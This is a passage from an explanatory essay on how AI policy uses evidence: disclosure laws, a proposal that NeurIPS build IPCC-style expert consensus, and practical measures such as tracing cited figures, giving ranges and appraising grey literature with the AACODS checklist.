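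Both sides could support laws that make companies disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues recommended more transparency from AI developers, independent evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. California enacted some of this in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such laws produce evidence without requiring lawmakers to first decide how big the risks are.

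Peer review is a poor threshold, since the 47 percent and 9 percent estimates of jobs at risk both passed it. It makes more sense to ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would be damaging and hard to reverse. A ministry can start a training programme based on a rough estimate and change the programme later, but it would need better evidence to close a benefit or ban a product.

### The proposal that AI conferences should seek consensus

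Bommasani thinks AI policy lacks a way to establish what experts agree on. Researchers already produce evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it, but nobody organises the discussions that could lead to a scientific consensus. Bommasani proposed that these be organised by NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

The alternatives seemed worse. The *International AI Safety Report* already took over a hundred people many months. The international AI summits were too political. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris talked about the full range of AI risks, but in 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

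The model is the IPCC, whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for likelihood and describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani expected critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much, and answered that the aim was not to make them agree on everything and that a good process would record their disagreement.

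The proposal has two weaknesses that Bommasani acknowledged less fully or not at all. The first is that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people there. Bommasani thought the conference could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like the ones it uses for reviewing papers, but those rules cover ties between individuals, not an industry's shared interest in lighter regulation. The second is that NeurIPS could speak with authority about what AI systems can do, but the experts on jobs and growth are mostly economists, who go to other conferences. Its members might agree on an estimate of job losses and still be no better at making one than the Oxford workshop was.

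The IPCC also gets some of its influence from the governments that approve its summaries. A minister can hardly dismiss a text that their own officials accepted line by line, but could easily ignore a conference statement.

### What officials and institutions could do now

Several measures would help readers without delaying anyone's decision, so people on either side of the dispute could accept them.

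| Measure | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name the authors, series and review status | A few words per citation | Modest; prevents confusion about whose estimate it is |
| Trace the number to its first source | Usually hours per number | Large; catches copying errors, missing conditions and invented sources |
| Give the range | Almost nothing | Moderate; shows readers how uncertain the estimate is |
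| Publish referee reports | High where an institution has no referees | Potentially large, but slow to build up |
| Publish code and data | Days of work per paper | Large for calculation errors, small for bad methods or invented data |
| Use an appraisal checklist | Under an hour per document | Small for papers from well-known institutions |

Citing "Cazzaniga and colleagues, an IMF Staff Discussion Note" avoids suggesting that the whole IMF stands behind a number. Few readers know what a Staff Discussion Note is, though, so "not externally reviewed" would be worth adding if true. The experiments with preprints suggest that even this label will not make most readers much more sceptical, but it would help the next official who copies the citation.

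Labelling unreviewed sources has become more necessary because journals now cite them too. Researchers used to mark preprints as "submitted" or "in print" when citing them. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) traces the first unlabelled citation of an arXiv preprint in *Nature* to December 2000. In the long-established journals with in-house editors that Miura and Sakata studied, nearly one in five articles cited at least one preprint in 2021, the peak year. A growing share of these citations went to preprints that no journal had published within two years, and Miura and Sakata ruled out the growing number of preprints as the explanation. They focused on biology, so the figures for economics or AI may differ. Even so, an official who cites only journal articles may be relying indirectly on unreviewed work, just as US agencies do when they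 read public comments full of preprints.

Tracing a figure to its source is the most useful measure for the time it takes. Getting from the IPCC's chapter to the unpublished study on the glaciers took three steps, and finding the year 2350 took one more check. Tracing would also have shown the British government that its 1.5 percentage points came from the optimistic scenario in a signed box. Citation errors are common even among researchers. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled studies of medical journals and found that about a quarter of the citations checked misrepresented the source, about half of them seriously. A ministry does not have time to trace every figure, but it can trace the two or three its decision depends on.

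Officials may leave out ranges because they fear looking unsure. In a 2020 article in *PNAS*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how showing uncertainty affects trust, including in an experiment on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, and their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Trust fell more when the uncertainty was stated in words. Giving the range "0.9 to 1.5 percent" in the British press release would therefore have reduced trust only slightly.

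Publishing referee reports lets outsiders see which objections the authors ignored. After each report, the IPCC puts its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies online, which allowed the 2010 committee to trace how the glacier mistake happened. Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues studied five journals that tried publishing referee reports and found in 2019 that it did not make people much less willing to review, though only about 8 percent of referees agreed to have their names published. The ECB, which has an editorial board, could try this soon. The IMF would first have to pay referees for its working papers or persuade academics to review them for free, and the papers would come out later.

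Publishing code takes less work, and the World Bank has shown that an institution can do it routinely. The main obstacle is confidential data, because firms that share payroll records seldom let anyone post them.

The best-known checklist for grey literature is AACODS, which Jess Tyndall, a librarian at Flinders University in Australia, published in 2010. The letters stand for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Under each heading, the reader answers questions such as whether the author is reputable, whether the document has a clear method, and whether it states its limits.

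The IMF's note on AI and jobs would do well on this checklist. Its authors are qualified, they explain their method and state its limits clearly, and the topic matters. It would lose a point for the lack of peer review. But the checklist would not lead a reader to notice that "high exposure" means above the median, which changes the meaning of the 40 percent more than any other fact. The MIT preprint would also have met most of the criteria in early 2025, because it came from a famous university and described its experiment in detail.

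AACODS is more useful for documents from unfamiliar organisations, where a reader may not know who funded the work. For an IMF or OECD paper, an official with an hour to spare would do better to read how the authors calculated the number.
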